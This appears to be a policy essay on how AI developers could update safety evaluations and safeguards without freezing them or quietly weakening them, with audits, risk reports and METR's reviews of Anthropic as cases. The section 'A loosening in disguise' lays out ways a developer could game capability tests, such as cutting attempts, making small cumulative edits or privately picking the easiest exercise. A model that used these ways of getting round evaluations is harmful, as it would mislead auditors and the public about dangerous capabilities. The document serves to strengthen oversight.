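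These industries can also measure risk in ways that AI developers cannot. Banks see some borrowers default every year, drug companies measure the impurities in a batch, and Euro NCAP records the forces on a crash-test dummy. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to estimate the chance of an accident from records of those failures. A limit such as 15% is useful only if people broadly agree on what they are measuring. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a new biology test changes the estimated chance of an attack.

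The other industries also change more slowly than AI. The EBA expects banks to update their machine-learning models infrequently, because credit risk is not supposed to change often. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by almost half during the two months' notice that banks give, and about a thousandfold during Euro NCAP's three-year cycle.

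## How could AI safety procedures improve without being loosened unnoticed?

Banks and nuclear plants can sort changes by how much they alter a measured risk. AI developers have no agreed measure of risk, so a reviewer has to pay more attention to how the developer made the change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies. It favours letting companies choose their methods while outsiders verify the companies' claims. Several designs could help, though most protect better against one problem, ossification or loosening, than the other.

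Suppose a developer tests its models with 300 biology questions and must put output filters on any model that scores 60 or more. Its last two models scored 97 and 98, so the test is saturated. Staff want to replace it with an exercise in which a model plans laboratory work and experts grade the plan. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

### Sorting changes by risk

State laws already require a developer to justify a material modification to its framework, but not a smaller edit. A developer and its auditor could sort changes to internal procedures into three groups. Staff would only have to record a trivial change, such as correcting a misspelled question. They could make a change that clearly tightens a procedure, such as lowering the limit from 60 to 55, and tell the auditor afterwards. Any change that might exempt a model from filters would need review first.

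Sorting reduces ossification, since staff can make many improvements without waiting and the auditor has more time for important changes. It fails if the developer puts a loosening in too light a category. For example, the developer might call the laboratory exercise stricter because it is harder than the questions it replaces, even though a generous limit could let it exempt more models. It would be safer to review every replacement of a test, and to use the stricter category whenever the developer and the auditor disagree.

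Material changes are hard to define for AI. Brundage and colleagues want every audit certificate to specify what would count as one, but they acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change in capability should matter.

### Rules that allow only tightening

A simpler rule is that a developer may make its procedures stricter but never laxer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies a version of this to safeguards against biological weapons, which may change only if the protection stays at least as strong. Anthropic's rule for its public safety goals is softer, as the company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it.

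Such a rule guards against loosening, and an auditor needs little expertise to enforce it when strength is easy to measure. But it would cause ossification if applied to tests, because the developer could add the laboratory exercise but never drop the questions.

A strict rule against weakening any safeguard can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests but also 3% of harmless ones from biology students. A new filter blocks 94.9% of dangerous requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones. Many people would switch, but the rule would forbid it. The rule therefore works better as a minimum for the whole set of safeguards than as a limit on each one. The developer could make up for the slightly weaker filter by, for example, monitoring suspicious accounts more closely, but somebody would have to judge whether the safeguards together were as strong as before.

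### Expiry dates and lapsing findings

When a developer introduces a test, it could also set an expiry date. Somebody would then have to make a case for keeping the test past that date, so staff who want to replace it would not have to start the argument.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, its safeguards and how people can use it. For example, an auditor might find that a model gives amateurs little help with weapons when its filters are on and it has no access to the web. If the developer then connected the model to the web, the finding would automatically be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. They compare this to aviation, where an organisation has to apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

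How often something is checked would also depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover things that change daily, such as a model's settings and how people use it. Homewood and colleagues suggest reviews every 12 months in all but their most minimal programme. With yearly reviews alone, a developer could replace its biology test in February and release several models before a reviewer saw the change, whereas a review triggered by the replacement would happen that month.

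Anthropic has tried both ideas on a small scale. In March 2025 it promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic claimed this conclusion would also hold for later models within a stated scope, so a model outside that scope would need a new argument.

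Expiry mainly reduces ossification, but it can loosen a procedure if nothing replaces the expired part. If the 300 questions expire and only a score of 60 triggers the filters, a new model has no score and arguably needs no filters. The safer default is to treat every new model as over the limit until the laboratory exercise that replaces the questions is ready. A developer that finds the filters burdensome would then have a reason to finish the exercise quickly, but one that doesn't mind them might never build it, and might not notice when a model approaches the next threshold.

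An expiry condition is probably better than a fixed expiry date. If a test's questions saturate after four months but expire after 12, the developer relies on a saturated test for eight months. The developer could instead retire the questions when two models in a row score above 90. But if every small update makes a finding lapse, people will start ignoring the warnings, and Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting.

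### Publishing both versions and the reasons

The EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's policy both require a record of what changed. The reasons for a change are as useful to record as the new wording. In its May 2025 changelog, Anthropic explained why its policy no longer required protection against skilled insiders who might steal a model. It argued that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, so the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk.

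Because Anthropic stated its reason, critics can do more than complain about the timing. They can point out that one employee who stole a model and posted it online would also give many people an unguarded copy, so the number of potential thieves may matter less than Anthropic suggested.

Published comparisons mostly guard against loosening. They may also make improvement easier, because a developer with a good reason for a change can point to it. But they cover only what is written down, and many frameworks don't name their biology tests. A useful comparison would have to include the internal instructions, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and who grades the answers. Publishing the test questions would ruin them, so the auditor could see the full comparison and the public a summary.

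Anthropic revised its report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was examining it. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February version and the one it received on 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed, so readers could find out which problems the revision had fixed.

### Auditing the goal instead of the method

Brundage and colleagues want audits to have "durable goals but evolving practices". In the biology example, the goal is to find out whether a model would significantly help an amateur make a weapon. The auditor would choose the measures, decide how to get the model to perform at its best, and define success and failure. It could also widen the audit if it found something unexpected. The developer would agree not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions without permission, so the questions would stay useful as tests for longer.

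Letting the auditor use its own tests is the most direct remedy for ossification, because the auditor doesn't need to defend the developer's old test. If models already score near the maximum on the 300 questions, the auditor can use its own laboratory exercise.

A developer could get a procedure wrongly loosened by looking for an auditor whose methods suit it. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a loosening, and the developer quietly consults three who judge independently. The chance that at least one approves is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for auditors this way. They also recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results.

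Letting auditors choose their own methods also makes audits harder to compare. If two auditors use different exercises and find two companies' models equally safe, a reader can't tell whether the exercises were equally demanding. Brundage and colleagues propose standardising the steps of an audit while leaving the choice of tests open. They also want someone to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

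Illinois has chosen a narrower audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains that the audit will review compliance rather than adequacy, so an auditor could approve the use of the saturated questions.

The industry is considering something closer to Euro NCAP, which takes the choice of tests away from carmakers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He wanted its testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A developer could not weaken such tests alone, but rivals would have to agree on replacements, and each would prefer tests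 on which its own models do well.

### Risk reports instead of pass marks

Anthropic's Risk Reports replace fixed scores with an argument about the overall danger. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures. It must also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. A developer under this rule could replace its biology test at any time, as long as it explained the change in the next report.

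The reports have revealed at least one serious lapse, though slowly. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its biological weapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted 11 months and could not have begun before May 2025, when Anthropic first turned on these filters, so it was already open when Anthropic published its previous report in February.

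Risk reports are good at reducing ossification because no particular test has to be kept. How well they protect against loosening depends on whether someone competent challenges their arguments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

METR has tried writing such a report itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during one month. METR stated that it had left out no information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An outside author can compare companies and has no product to defend, but still depends on those companies for access.

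### What happened when outsiders reviewed a replaced test

A METR review examined nearly the same problem as the one in the biology example. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence did not establish this.

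The key question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Employees also read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

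Five of the 16 participants at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

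METR recommended that Anthropic run a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested other evidence, such as how quickly AI research was becoming more efficient. It did not ask Anthropic to go back to the saturated tests. This is only one case, but it is some of the best evidence that an outside reviewer can criticise a new method without favouring the old one.

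The review was less effective as a barrier. It began on 6 March 2026, and METR published it on 8 May. By then Opus 4.6 had been public for months, and METR said its conclusions did not cover Anthropic's newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR also relied partly on Opus 4.6's time in public use, because it counted the lack of credible reports of the model automating research as evidence of safety. A reviewer who had to approve a model before release would not have had this evidence.

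Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, although it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. In its rules for a full external review, Anthropic already promises that reviewers can publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how it treated them.

### Replacing the biology test step by step

A developer could combine these designs into one process. The deadlines here are illustrative.

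| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Testing staff | Report that two models in a row scored above 90, so the questions expire and every new model gets filters |
| Weeks 1–4 | Testing staff and auditor | Staff propose the exercise and classify it as a change that needs review, and the auditor checks the category |
| Weeks 5–8 | Testing staff | Run both tests on six older models and file the evidence |
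| Weeks 9–12 | Auditor, safeguards staff and a board committee | Raise objections, which the committee settles before it publishes a summary |
| Next two releases | Testing staff | Run both tests on each new model and keep the filters on |
| After the second release | Auditor | Confirms that the exercise works as expected, after which staff retire the questions |

As in any overlap run, some of the six older models should have scored close to the old limit of 60. Before staff test the newest model, they should commit to how they will calculate the equivalent limit on the exercise, say 30. They should also file the testing conditions, their reasons for the change and the results of every other exercise they tried.

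An objector would have to name a danger that the exercise might miss. Otherwise, a cautious auditor could delay any change by asking for more paperwork. The White House accord already asks each company for a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That committee could settle objections. If nobody objected within four weeks, the change would go ahead, so an auditor couldn't block it by failing to respond, though an overworked auditor might let a bad change through.

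The filters stay on throughout the process, so delay mostly harms the developer and the users whose harmless requests they block. But the process can't be much slower, because at the pace METR has measured, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow by about 70% in 12 weeks.

### A loosening in disguise

Suppose the developer wants to sell its next model without filters. The model scores 42 on the exercise, over the equivalent limit of 30.

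The crudest trick is to set the limit at 50 and claim that the test is now tougher. The auditor would probably catch this from the overlap run, unless the developer had filed results only for recent models, whose scores on the questions are too close to 100 to show the equivalent limit.

A loosening would be harder to notice if the developer kept the limit at 30 but gave the model one attempt instead of ten, lowering its score to 28. A published comparison of frameworks would show no change, and a compliance reviewer would find 28 within the limit. But an auditor who reran the exercise under the filed conditions would get about 42 and ask about the discrepancy.

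The developer could also make the change gradually. If seven small edits each lower the model's score by 5%, it drops from 42 to about 29. Staff might honestly classify every edit as trivial. The auditor could catch this by rerunning the exercise once a year under the original conditions, which would measure the total effect.

The process is weakest if staff privately try five exercises before they propose one, and choose the exercise on which the new model happens to do worst. They are supposed to file all five results, but the auditor may never learn about the other four. Pre-registration would not help, because they would register their plan only after these trials. An employee might report this, or the auditor's own exercise might give a much more worrying result. Otherwise, the loosening would look like a well-documented improvement.

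### Who would do the reviewing?

The most serious objection to flexible rules is that they need auditors who are expert and independent, and few exist. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. Companies could still face penalties of up to $3 million. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks that the 2028 start date leaves enough time, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop the expertise.

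Time may not be enough, because even plenty of trained auditors might disagree about the laboratory exercise. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

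Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months, with access to internal documents and staff, might cost $1 million or more. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.2%. It is harder to keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten its independence. If the six companies in the accord were an auditor's only clients and paid equally, each would provide about 17%. Brundage and colleagues recognise that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other kinds of work.

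Some rules already limit ties between auditors and developers. In Illinois, neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer still hires the auditor, and presumably pays it. For a full external review, Anthropic also excludes reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve its choice of reviewer. Stricter rules leave fewer candidates, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but let them help if they disclose those shares.

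They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms. It could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and it could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper (2026). To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help by committing to work with new review organisations, which would assure them of demand.

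Until there are more experts, developers could reserve them for decisions that require their expertise. An auditor without much knowledge of AI can check that staff tested six older models, filed the results and kept the filters on. Only an expert can judge whether the laboratory exercise measures the right abilities and whether staff got the model's best performance. If no expert is available, the filters should stay on by default. Because the developer then bears much of the burden of the shortage, it has a reason to help end it.

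This default works for filters because a developer can keep selling a filtered model. Developers would find it much harder to accept if crossing the threshold meant halting development. A developer that could not find a reviewer would then have to stop work, and would probably insist on judging the new test itself.
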